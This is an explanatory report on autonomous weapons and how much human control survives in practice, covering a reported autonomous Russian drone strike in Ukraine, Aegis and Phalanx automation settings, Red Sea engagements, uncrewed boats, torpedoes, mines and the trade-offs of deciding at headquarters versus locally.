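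Three days later about six drones flew into the city without transmitting. Their operators had sent them toward a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. As one drone approached, its software reportedly selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit the wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries.

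The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and people who had examined the wreckage. They said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones contained small commercial computers made by Nvidia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so specialists could see the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

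The human operators had authorised an attack on a petrol station in a city, and after launch they could neither see who was there nor stop the drone. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad flying rather than a bad choice of target. A pilot with working video might have steered round the building, or seen the people and turned away, but might also have hit the propane tanks as intended, with even worse results.

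### Was it fully autonomous?

The case for autonomous targeting rests mainly on the code, because neither the missing antennas nor the stored terrain images prove it. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without a link might simply follow a programmed route. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing camera images with stored ones in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

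The investigators who described the code were Ukrainian, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the computers in two drones that had failed to explode in other attacks. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Bondar told the newspaper that, if the findings are confirmed, these three deaths would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

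Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. A preprogrammed tool can still meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

Meduza describes operators who program a drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where a computer picks the final object. Whether the software selected the target then depends on what counts as the target. The software selected it if it was the propane tanks, but if it was the petrol station, people had selected it before launch and the software only chose where to strike. Upgraded Lancets reportedly aim at a vehicle's weak points, and few people would call a drone autonomous for that alone. Hindustan Times, however, writes that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target.

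To help decide between the two descriptions, investigators could run the recovered software on video of propane tanks somewhere other than the programmed station. If the software started an attack, the operators had set only an area and a type of target. If it did not, the drone would be closer to a guided weapon with a fixed destination, although still one that nobody could stop.

The V2U is a stronger example of a weapon choosing targets independently, if it really does search along roads with no particular site in its program. However, the evidence about its targeting comes largely from its behaviour. At Zaporizhzhia, people chose a narrower area, but specialists say they have read the instructions for recognising targets. In both cases, specialists could establish that there was no communications link far more easily than they could determine the extent of the search. That difficulty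 would also make a treaty rule hard to verify.

The claim that these deaths were the first is also uncertain. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) limits it to deaths that Russia inflicted, so it does not rule out the earlier deaths of two soldiers in the reported Bakhmut test. CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though casualties can include the wounded.

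### Whether nearby troops need less autonomy

Troops close to the enemy can see what they are attacking, which helps their judgement and might suggest that they need the least autonomy. An infantry team may know which houses people still live in, where the neighbouring platoon is and what the truck on the road was doing an hour ago. Much of this never reaches higher headquarters.

But the drone can lose its link even when the team is near. The effect of jamming depends on how far the drone is from the pilot compared with how far it is from the jammer. If both transmit with equal power in open space, a jammer at the target that cuts the link at 500 metres when the pilot is five kilometres away would cut it at 100 metres when the pilot is one kilometre away. For a drone flying at 90 km/h, moving the team four kilometres closer would therefore shorten the last stretch without control from 20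 seconds to four. It would also put the team within range of many more weapons, and among the friendly jammers that infantry use to protect themselves.

Nearby troops mostly need a drone that can finish the flight after they have chosen the target. Target lock provides this, and fibre-optic control often makes target lock unnecessary. Letting the drone also choose targets makes more sense at the Hornet's distances, where nobody on the ground can see the road and a truck may have left before a person could approve the attack.

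Small units still have reasons to want more autonomy. They are short of pilots, and a team that transmits may attract artillery fire. But near the front line, their own soldiers may be only a few hundred metres from the enemy's, and both armies still drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Software that recognises a type of vehicle could easily attack one from its own side.

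## Ships, uncrewed boats and undersea weapons

A warship's crew, radars and defensive weapons are all in one hull, connected by cables. Jamming can stop a radar from detecting targets, but it doesn't affect the cables, so the crew seldom loses contact with its weapons the way drone pilots in Ukraine do. An officer in the combat information centre can order a weapon to fire or stop firing with almost no delay. But anti-ship missiles are fast and come into view late, so the officer may have very little time to decide.

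### The radar horizon

The Earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is fairly close. The greatest distance at which the radar can detect it, in kilometres, is roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The constant allows for the air, which normally bends radar waves slightly downward. Unusual weather can make the distance longer or shorter.

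A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second it takes 31 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding, because the ship's own missile needs time to fly out and meet the attacker. Until January 2024, American destroyers in the Red Sea had intercepted such missiles at eight miles (13 kilometres) or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. If r is the distance of the interception and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the attacking missile and the interceptor, the time left for detecting, deciding and launching is

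t = (d − r)/v₁ − r/v₂

The table uses r = 13 kilometres and an illustrative average interceptor speed of 900 metres per second. All three attackers fly at an altitude of 5 metres.

| Attacker | Speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time left before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 m/s | 9 minutes | Almost 5 minutes |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 31 seconds | 2 seconds |

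Nobody can identify a target and approve a shot in two seconds. If the captain accepts an interception at five kilometres instead, the crew gets about 20 seconds against the supersonic missile, but will hardly have time for a second shot if the first misses.

Raising the radar to 40 metres would add about 25 seconds of warning against the subsonic missile and 8 against the supersonic one. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect either missile from about 235 kilometres, giving 13 minutes' warning of the slower one. The ship would then depend on a radio link to the aircraft, although a missile's position and course fit into a short message.

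### What an Aegis captain authorises in advance

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to the computers that control the ship's missiles. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says the system's automation minimises dependence on operators. The captain decides how much of that automation to use.

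Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings. The times in the table are from a simulator demonstration that Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage, arranged for Scharre.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What a person must do | Time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the object on the radar display | Prepare the shot and order it | Well under a minute |
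| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Make the final decision | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the steps | Take a positive action before firing | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets its criteria | Nothing, though the crew can stop it | A few heartbeats |

A crew can apply several settings at once, for example Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. The criteria are if-then rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, a rule can refer to an object's position, course, speed and identity, its answer to an electronic "friend or foe" query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

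The ship's officers and senior sailors begin writing the rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the area would make Aegis fire in peacetime. Only the captain, or a tactical action officer the captain has authorized in writing, can activate the rules. The captain therefore makes the main decision about an Auto-Special attack before the target appears, but the people who wrote and tested the rules are on board when the missile launches.

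The crew can also stop Aegis. None of the ship's weapons can fire until someone turns the key of the Fire Inhibit Switch to green. In Galluch's demonstration, the tactical action officer left the key at red even with Auto-Special active, turned it to green when a threat appeared, and turned it back to red as soon as the missile had launched. In a final test, the crew let Aegis fire a simulated missile and then pressed a button that destroyed it in flight.

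Used in this way, even Auto-Special involves something close to human approval, since the officer has seen a threat before turning the key. But the key applies to all targets. While it is green, Aegis can fire at anything that meets its criteria, and turning it to red also prevents the ship from firing missiles at real attackers. An officer who doubts one radar contact out of five needs a slower remedy, such as changing the rules or destroying the missile after launch. If the interceptor flies 13 kilometres at 900 metres per second, the officer has at most 14 seconds to destroy it.

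Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no rules active, as long as they were tested and ready. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. Montgomery found that the Navy deliberately kept a human step before firing. The operators she interviewed thought a person, normally the captain, should make the decision. They also distrusted the automatic mode because they did not fully understand how the rules interacted, and because weather and coastlines can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones.

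Montgomery considers this caution increasingly dangerous. She opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze near a Chinese-held reef, in which supersonic missiles hit the ship while the key is still off. The two-second figure in the table supports her concern. But the operators' worry about false contacts is also reasonable, because a more automatic system would fire at more of them. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders can't tell which danger is greater.

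### Phalanx

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, meant to shoot down missiles that get past the ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000) describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the gun's computer searches for targets, determines which are threats, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. The operator can also break off an attack.

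In manual mode, then, the gun needs the operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto. Because the gun is a few metres from the operator, a veto takes only as long as the operator needs to perceive and decide, plus the gun's response time. That still uses most of the available time when the target is a few kilometres away. In automatic mode, the decision that matters most is when to switch the gun on and how long to leave it on.

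Crews on some ships without Aegis can make a similar choice for several weapons at once. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page of the same manual, the Ship Self-Defense System combines reports from several sensors. It then either recommends an attack to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires weapons and launches decoys itself.

### The Red Sea since 2023

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Over 15 months they attacked US warships 170 times and merchant ships 140 times, according to Defense One (2025).

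At about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. US Central Command's statement left out how close the missile had come (CENTCOM, 2024). CNN reported that it was within a mile of the ship and that the crew used Phalanx for the first time in the campaign. Houthi cruise missiles fly at an estimated 1,100 km/h (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, the missile would have taken about 37 seconds to get from eight miles to one mile from the ship, and about five more seconds to hit it.

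A defence official confirmed that Phalanx was used but declined to explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The radar may have detected the missile late, interceptors may have missed, or the crew may have held fire while checking what it was. Human caution would have caused the delay only in the last case. It is also unclear from these reports whether Phalanx was in automatic mode, so the best-known case of close-range defence doesn't show whether a person approved the shot.

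Two destroyer captains said they had seconds to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles. In a CBS interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason said his ship detected the missiles one to two minutes before impact and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney put the time at 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" in Nieberg (2024), *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. In that time his crew had to work out whether the missile was heading for them and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

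A ship can detect a ballistic missile from much further away because the missile climbs high above the horizon, but it is also much faster. At 3,000 miles per hour, the speed an admiral mentioned in the CBS interview, it covers 20 kilometres in 15 seconds. Working out where it will land and the interceptor's flight presumably take up much of the minute or two of warning.

The captains gave these estimates to reporters, and neither said which Aegis setting the crew used. Both described people making a decision, which suggests that the crews did not leave the system to fire on its own. Robertson also stressed his complete confidence in his tactical action officers, so one of them may often have made the decision.

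Many of the attacks came slowly enough for a person to consider each one. On 26 December 2023 the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 12 drones and five missiles in ten hours, or one every 35 minutes on average. Other attacks were more concentrated. The USS Spruance shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones in one fight, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Disclosed How Many of Each of Its Surface-to-Air Missiles*.

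Crews could often prepare before the missiles were launched. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that the Houthis would send a reconnaissance drone and then fire five or ten minutes later. A captain who recognises that pattern has time to activate the rules and put an officer at the key. In the six to nine hours before the destroyer USS Stockdale came under attack, its crew adjusted its radar and tactics at least three times using analysis from a naval base ashore, according to Defense One. A captain with only 9 to 15 seconds to act would not have had time to call the analysts.

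CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* considers the risk to bystanders relatively low when ships defend themselves. That is true far out at sea, but the Red Sea is one of the world's main shipping routes. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, in Air University's *Admiral*, described crews fighting off missiles at night while steering among merchant vessels. The air can be crowded too. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and a US cruiser shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in 2024.

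### Long-range anti-ship missiles

A ship's crew has much less control over the missiles it fires at distant ships than over Aegis. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre points out that people can take back control of Aegis at once if something goes wrong, but not of a weapon that has left to hunt for targets.

The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service in the early 1980s. The crew fired it toward an enemy ship, using an estimate of the distance. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), if the missile found nothing on arrival, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it.

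The area to search is about

A = π(s × T)²

where s is the target's top speed and T the time since someone last knew its position. Suppose the target is 400 kilometres away and can make 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second. A missile flying at 240 metres per second takes 28 minutes to get there. The ship may have moved 26 kilometres by then, so it could be anywhere within about 2,100 square kilometres. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the area grows to 9,000. At a tenth of the range, with a fresh sighting, it is only 21.

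If a missile has to search 2,100 square kilometres of empty ocean, the only large ship there is probably the right one. On a busy route, the missile may find a tanker first, and its software has to distinguish the tanker from the target. A faster missile, flying at 900 metres per second, would have to search only about 150 square kilometres. Higher speed therefore makes the attackers less likely to hit the wrong ship, though it also leaves the defenders little time to respond.

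With a data link, the crew could correct the missile's course or cancel the attack, but the horizon formula also applies to radio contact. If the ship's antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, direct contact ends after 28 kilometres, less than two minutes into the missile's 28-minute flight. At 500 metres, the missile could stay in contact for about 110 kilometres, but an enemy radar 20 metres above the water could also detect it from that distance. Beyond direct radio range, the crew would need a satellite or a relay aircraft.

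Data links also have drawbacks. CNAS describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American weapon that could search 62 square miles by itself for missile launchers on land. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of it attacking the wrong target was too high, especially in larger areas or longer searches. According to CNAS, a data link could have solved this problem but would have made the weapon more expensive and created new vulnerabilities.

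### Uncrewed boats

Distant operators can usually control a small uncrewed boat only by satellite. A boat with its antenna three metres above the water loses direct radio contact with a 20-metre mast after about 26 kilometres, and with a similar boat after about 14 kilometres.

In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage interrupted a US Navy test off California and left about two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing in the water for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. Intermittent connection problems had disrupted other tests in the weeks before.

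The report doesn't explain whether the boats stopped by design or because no new orders arrived. Either way, a boat can stop, unlike a missile. An hour after losing contact, a boat drifting in a current of two kilometres an hour is within two kilometres of its last known position, while one that carried on at 30 knots would be 55 kilometres away. Stopping was clearly the better outcome for a test off California, but in a war a drifting boat is easy to sink or capture, so commanders will be tempted to let boats continue.

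The outage affected every boat at once. On a crewed ship, losing the satellite link cuts the captain off from headquarters, but the crew can still see, steer and fire.

A working satellite network can also have too little capacity. In tests in April 2025, Starlink's connection was unreliable because controlling several boats and flying drones took so much data. The Navy's safety report on those tests also criticised radios and a network system from two other companies, so adding another supplier may not solve the problem.

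Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of having Starlink almost everywhere justify accepting its vulnerabilities. His argument is reasonable for boats that scout or carry supplies, but for armed boats it depends on what they do when they lose contact.

### Torpedoes, mines and uncrewed submarines

Seawater absorbs the radio waves that carry most data, so submerged vehicles communicate mainly by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes nearly seven seconds each way over 10 kilometres. At just 360 metres, the delay matches that of a signal sent through a geostationary satellite.

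Underwater links are also slow and unreliable. Suppose one carries 1 kbit/s over 10 kilometres (an illustrative value, since rates vary greatly with distance and noise). A 100-byte veto would arrive after about 7.5 seconds. A 12-kilobyte picture would take more than a minute and a half, and the link would be too slow for video.

Even so, there may be time to stop a torpedo. At 50 knots it takes six and a half minutes to travel 10 kilometres, so a veto sent in 7.5 seconds could arrive with minutes to spare. The main difficulty is knowing when to send one, because the submarine's crew may not know what the torpedo has detected. A loud acoustic message would also reveal the submarine's position.

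Many torpedoes therefore trail a thin wire, like the cable of a fibre-optic drone. While the wire is intact, the crew can receive data from the torpedo, steer it to another target or shut it down. If the wire breaks, the torpedo has only its own sonar and the instructions it already has. The American Fido torpedo of 1943 had no wire. Aircraft dropped it near a German submarine, and it steered toward the noise its underwater microphones picked up. The aircrew chose where and when to drop it but could not control it afterwards.

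Human control of mines has to rely on limits that people set weeks or months earlier. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, consisted of a torpedo in a container anchored to the floor of the deep ocean. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released the torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of a mistake to have been extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and the crews of friendly submarines would know where the mines were.

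The first of those reasons is weaker now than it was in 1979, because research institutes and companies also operate underwater vehicles, though few sound like a military submarine. The second depends on telling every friendly submarine where the mines are, and submerged submarines are hard to contact. If a ceasefire begins while the mines are active, someone has to recover them or switch them off by sound. A short coded signal could in principle switch them off, but it would have to reach every mine, and an enemy who learned the code could use it to clear the minefield. CAPTOR chose its own targets, but the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines.

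Uncrewed submarines can lie in wait for long periods, as mines do, but they can also move. CNA notes that both crewed submarines and uncrewed vehicles operate alone for long periods because communication is limited. An uncrewed submarine that travels at five knots and raises an antenna every six hours can move 55 kilometres between contacts, and its operators cannot approve or veto its actions for most of that time.

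Commanders could require an uncrewed submarine to surface and ask permission before attacking. If it takes ten minutes to surface, send a picture and receive permission, a target ship travelling at 15 knots will have moved 4.6 kilometres. The submarine may no longer be able to catch it, and its raised antenna may have revealed the submarine's position. The delay matters much less if the target is at anchor or in harbour.

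### Whether a larger crew keeps more control

A destroyer has a crew of hundreds, strong radars and plenty of electrical power, so people on board may be able to keep more control than an infantry team can. They have better information about most approaching targets. Much of the control also comes from experience, and Galluch had served for 18 years before he took command of his ship.

But only a few of those people take part in the decision. Galluch put the watch at ten or twelve people, who may also have to direct fighters, launch a helicopter and fight off small boats. Suppose eight subsonic missiles appear at once and the crew has the 35 seconds calculated above. If the captain needs ten seconds for each missile, near the low end of the times Smith and Robertson gave, the captain can decide on three. A tactical action officer sharing the work might bring the number to six. More sailors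 at other consoles would not raise that number, because they don't have the authority to fire.

Against such an attack, Galluch would activate all his prepared rules with one button. The captain then authorises every shot at once, and nobody examines each target. This is easier to justify at sea than over a village, because hardly anything civilian flies five metres above the water toward a warship at 300 metres per second. Ships can give up some human control because their targets are unusually easy to describe in advance. Slower aircraft at ordinary heights are much harder to tell apart, but they also give the crew more time.

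A larger crew gives no more control over a weapon that is out of contact. A destroyer's crew can't call off an anti-ship missile that has no link once launched, whereas two soldiers with a fibre-optic drone can call off its attack in the last seconds.

Having a crew on board matters most in a submarine. A submerged crewed submarine has no better link to headquarters than an uncrewed one, but its captain can listen to a contact for half an hour and decide not to fire.

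## Headquarters and remotely flown aircraft

A headquarters on land may be thousands of kilometres from its weapons, whereas a ship's captain is usually on the same ship as the weapons. Headquarters staff therefore depend on communication links for nearly everything they know about an attack.

### What each headquarters sends and receives

In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for RUSI, Watling (2023) divides the work of an army's networks into three jobs, namely command, control and convergence. Convergence means letting neighbouring units see each other's positions and adjust to one another without waiting for orders. The table gives his ratings and the network he proposes for each job.

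| Job | Delay it tolerates | Data it needs | Distance | Proposed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Medium | Low | Short | Radios that relay each other's messages |
| Control | Low | Medium | Medium | A "kill web" that sends each message by the fastest route open at the time |
| Command | High | High | Long | A "combat cloud", a shared store of files that units reach mainly by satellite |

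A company mainly needs its soldiers and vehicles to have the same information about the battlefield. A soldier who spots a vehicle has to send only its position, its type and the time. If 120 soldiers and vehicles each send 100 bytes every ten seconds, the total is under 10 kbit/s, not counting retransmission by relays. One stream of basic video needs about 200 times as much.

According to Watling, most small units can't power high-capacity links because soldiers can carry only so many batteries. Over the same radio channel, sending 40 times as much data per second takes at least 40 times the transmitting power. Near the ground, the power needed rises with roughly the fourth power of distance, so sending data twice as far takes about 16 times the power. Radios that relay messages also use their batteries on other people's traffic. Watling warns that a headquarters could leave the infantry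 without communications if it routinely sends its own data through infantry radios.

A brigade has vehicles and generators, so it can run faster links. It needs them to control artillery and longer-range drones, because a target may move before a slow message arrives. Urgent messages have to go first, because the track of an incoming missile is useless after a few seconds, while a patrol's routine report can wait. Watling points out that a senior commander's request may therefore have to wait behind a junior soldier's report.

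A joint headquarters can tolerate more delay, but its commander needs a fuller picture that includes supplies, neighbouring forces and what the enemy is probably planning. If the staff send a brigade 50 megabytes of maps, photographs and orders, the transfer takes a little over three minutes at 2 Mbit/s and more than two hours at 50 kbit/s. Either may be fast enough for an attack the next day. Deciding a minute sooner also makes little difference if a unit needs six hours to drive to its new position.

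With a combat cloud, the sender and the recipient don't have to be connected at the same time. Watling imagines four hidden supply trucks that connect by satellite at an agreed time, collect an order and disconnect. A commander could use the same method to send a drone team its limits on area, time and type of target. But a veto has to arrive before impact, so it needs a link that is open during the attack.

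### The danger of concentrating analysis

Small units can't examine all the data from sensors on a modern battlefield, so armies tend to move the analysis up to headquarters, which have more computers and staff and can compare more sources. Watling thinks that small units are more likely to report false targets when they sense things beyond their line of sight, because they have fewer kinds of sensor to check against each other.

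A large headquarters is also easy to find and hit. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, brigade headquarters grew far too large to use against an enemy with long-range missiles. Watling calls it ironic that directing such missiles is one of the tasks that most needs fast links and central analysis, while the enemy's missiles make the headquarters doing this work so vulnerable.

Losing a headquarters has the same effect as losing the link to it. Attacks that need its approval stop, but attacks it could only veto go ahead.

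Watling proposes dispersing the staff and automating much of their work. He estimates that a headquarters for controlling fire could fit into ten vehicle-mounted containers and seven other vehicles. It might hide among the lorries at a supermarket depot. Fibre-optic cables would connect it to transmitters some distance away, so an enemy who located a transmitter would not have found the staff. Planners and intelligence officers could work elsewhere, even in another country.

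Dispersal makes it harder for staff to consult each other. A commander with a quick question may guess rather than wait for a remote intelligence team to answer, and the team may take the silence to mean that nobody needs its help. In the village example, that team might be the one that suspects the missile truck is a decoy.

In 2023 Watling cited Ukraine's Starlink terminals as a demonstration that a combat cloud would be robust. Starlink has coped well with jamming, but a software fault or a decision by its owner can disconnect an entire army. In July 2025 a worldwide outage cut off Starlink along the whole Ukrainian front for about two and a half hours, according to Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces. In February 2026 Starlink's owner disconnected Russian troops.

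New command networks can also show data to the wrong people. In September 2025 an internal US Army memo rated an early version of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control network as very high risk, partly because it couldn't control which users saw which data. Army officials said they had dealt with the problems quickly.

Watling expects disruption to be normal and wants the network to show users when their information is out of date. A map that still shows a truck where someone saw it half an hour ago is useful for planning but dangerous to use for an attack unless the symbol also shows how old the sighting is.

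### A Reaper crew on another continent

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone that can carry guided missiles and bombs and stay in the air for most of a day. A pilot flies it over a satellite link, often from Nevada, while a sensor operator works the camera and the laser that guides its missiles. Other people watch the camera's video from elsewhere. The table shows a typical arrangement, though details vary between countries and missions.

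| Person | Where | What they see | Part in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local crew | An airfield in the region | The runway and live video | None; they handle take-off and landing |
| Pilot and sensor operator | Often the United States | Live video by satellite | Aim and fire, and can break off the attack |
| Intelligence analysts | Often another American base | The same video, with earlier reports | Advise |
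| Controller with ground troops | Near the fighting | The ground nearby and sometimes the drone's video | Clears the crew to fire in support of the troops |
| Commander and legal adviser | A regional headquarters | Video, intelligence and the positions of friendly forces | The commander authorises attacks that the rules reserve for that level |

A local crew has traditionally handled take-off and landing because the satellite link has a delay of half a second to two seconds. An aircraft landing at 50 metres per second on a normal three-degree slope descends 2.6 metres every second. If a gust pushes it down just above the runway, it may hit the ground before a correction from Nevada arrives. The local crew uses a direct radio link with much less delay, then hands the aircraft over to the remote crew once it has climbed. At several thousand metres, an error of a few metres hardly matters and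 the autopilot does most of the flying.

Newer equipment lets the Reaper take off and land automatically while the distant crew supervises by satellite. The aircraft makes the quick corrections itself, so armed forces need fewer people at the local airfield.

The crew can prevent some mistakes after firing. A laser-guided missile flies toward the spot that the sensor operator is marking, so the operator can steer it onto empty ground by moving the laser. Suppose the missile flies for 25 seconds. The satellite delay, the operator's reaction and the weapon's response together take 2.5 to 4 seconds, so the crew can still turn the missile away if a bus appears in about the first 20 seconds. If only an analyst notices the bus and it takes 20 seconds to warn the crew, they have almost no time left.

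If the satellite link fails, a Reaper normally flies a route that the crew programmed earlier. It can fire only on the crew's command, so it cannot attack if the link fails before launch. If the link fails after launch, the crew can no longer steer the missile elsewhere.

### The case for deciding at headquarters

With a good link, senior commanders can combine live video with information that the people near the target don't have. In the village example, only the headquarters knows about the friendly patrol and the suspected decoy. A commander who also had the drone's video could consider all of this with a lawyer present. Headquarters staff may also have time to watch a building for days, which no FPV pilot can do.

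The scarcity of some weapons is another reason to control them centrally. Watling argues that a battalion in trouble doesn't know whether another battalion is in worse trouble, or what enemy force is approaching the front. If it controlled the best missiles, it might use them on the wrong targets. He therefore thinks central control of fire will usually give the best results, though he would let a battalion call directly on guns assigned to support it.

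According to Watling, the headquarters of the US XVIII Airborne Corps used satellite data during the war in Ukraine to tell whether Russian artillery was about to fire, and warned Ukrainian units within minutes. No infantry company could have collected this information itself.

A headquarters can assign people to question the identification of a target, while an FPV pilot with a failing battery has nobody to do that. A larger staff can still make mistakes, as when Americans watching live video from far away misjudged a civilian convoy in Uruzgan in 2010.

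### The case for deciding locally

Mission command is an older approach in which a commander states the aim and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke did much to develop it in the nineteenth century, when battlefields had become too large for one person to direct in detail. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that Western armies profess mission command but have built networks that let distant headquarters control the battlefield in detail. They fear that these networks will reverse the shift towards delegation. A commander who can reach every unit may start directing each one's movements instead of guiding subordinates.

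They also expect senior leaders with direct access to the battlefield to bypass their own advisers. This weakens the argument about legal advice, because generals receive the live video whether or not they consult a lawyer.

Watling favours central control of fire but warns against directing individual units from above. A division's commander might notice an area that nobody is watching and order a reconnaissance unit to cover it. The unit's own commander may not know about the order and may be relying on the unit elsewhere. Under the older procedure, that commander could have objected or asked for more troops. Watling also worries that generals absorbed in a small fight will neglect to plan the next one.

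Central approval can also create a queue. Suppose three brigades each request approval for four attacks an hour, and a check takes four minutes on average. If the times between requests and the lengths of the checks vary randomly, and one general makes every decision, a request waits 16 minutes on average before the general looks at it. If each brigade commander decides instead, the average wait is about a minute and a half.

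Requests in this example wait because a single general handles them all, not because of the distance. If the general authorised three officers at headquarters to share the same requests, the average wait would fall to about six seconds, because any free officer could take the next one. A headquarters can therefore be faster than separate brigades, but only if its commander delegates.

A failed link is a bigger problem when headquarters directs attacks centrally. If a company has to ask before every attack, jamming stops it from attacking, even when its soldiers can see the target. A commander can avoid this by authorising some attacks in advance. But soldiers who have always waited for approval may not be ready to use that authority.

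The amount of data is another reason to decide locally. The message "Friendly patrol in the village from 0400, hold fire" fits into 100 bytes, while a minute of basic video takes about 15 megabytes, or 150,000 times as much. It is usually easier to tell the pilot what headquarters knows than to show headquarters everything the pilot sees. What headquarters knows also tends to change more slowly than what the pilot sees. A message about the patrol may be valid for an hour, while a bus can arrive in seconds.

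This favours local decisions on most attacks, within limits that headquarters sets and updates. Headquarters has a stronger claim to decide when the choice depends on comparing many targets, when the intelligence is too secret to share, or when a mistake could widen the war. Even then, someone close to the target should be able to stop the attack.

### Who would command American autonomous weapons

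The United States plans to bring its separate drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command. An officer of four-star rank, normally the highest, would lead it, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, according to Vincent. Each service would also set up its own component of the command, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

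The published plans suggest that this officer will mainly support other commanders rather than direct autonomous weapons in battle, despite the new command's name. Under the founding memorandum, the command will support existing regional commands such as Central Command, according to *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026). The mission statement that Vincent quotes is mostly about building and sustaining unmanned systems, though it also mentions delivering "persistent combat power". Most likely, the new command will supply weapons and trained people, and regional commanders will decide how to use them.

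These plans don't settle who would authorise a particular attack or who could veto it. The command's legal powers are also uncertain. Creating the command requires legislation, but the Pentagon memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

### "Meaningful human command"

Many governments and campaigners have argued that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose "meaningful human command" instead. They describe meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They argue that such oversight sacrifices the speed that makes autonomous machines useful and depends on communication links that an enemy will attack.

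Under their proposal, a commander would give a machine an aim, limits and instructions about when to report. The machine would decide how to do the task and could pass parts of it to other machines. People in the chain of command would remain responsible for the result. The term comes from Devitt (2023), who suggested writing instructions for weapons much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

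Control and command differ less than this suggests. In their account of meaningful human control, Horowitz and Scharre already accept missiles that nobody can recall, provided the operator understands how they will behave. Limits set before launch are also a form of control. The proposal is new mainly in how much it would let a machine interpret its orders after launch.

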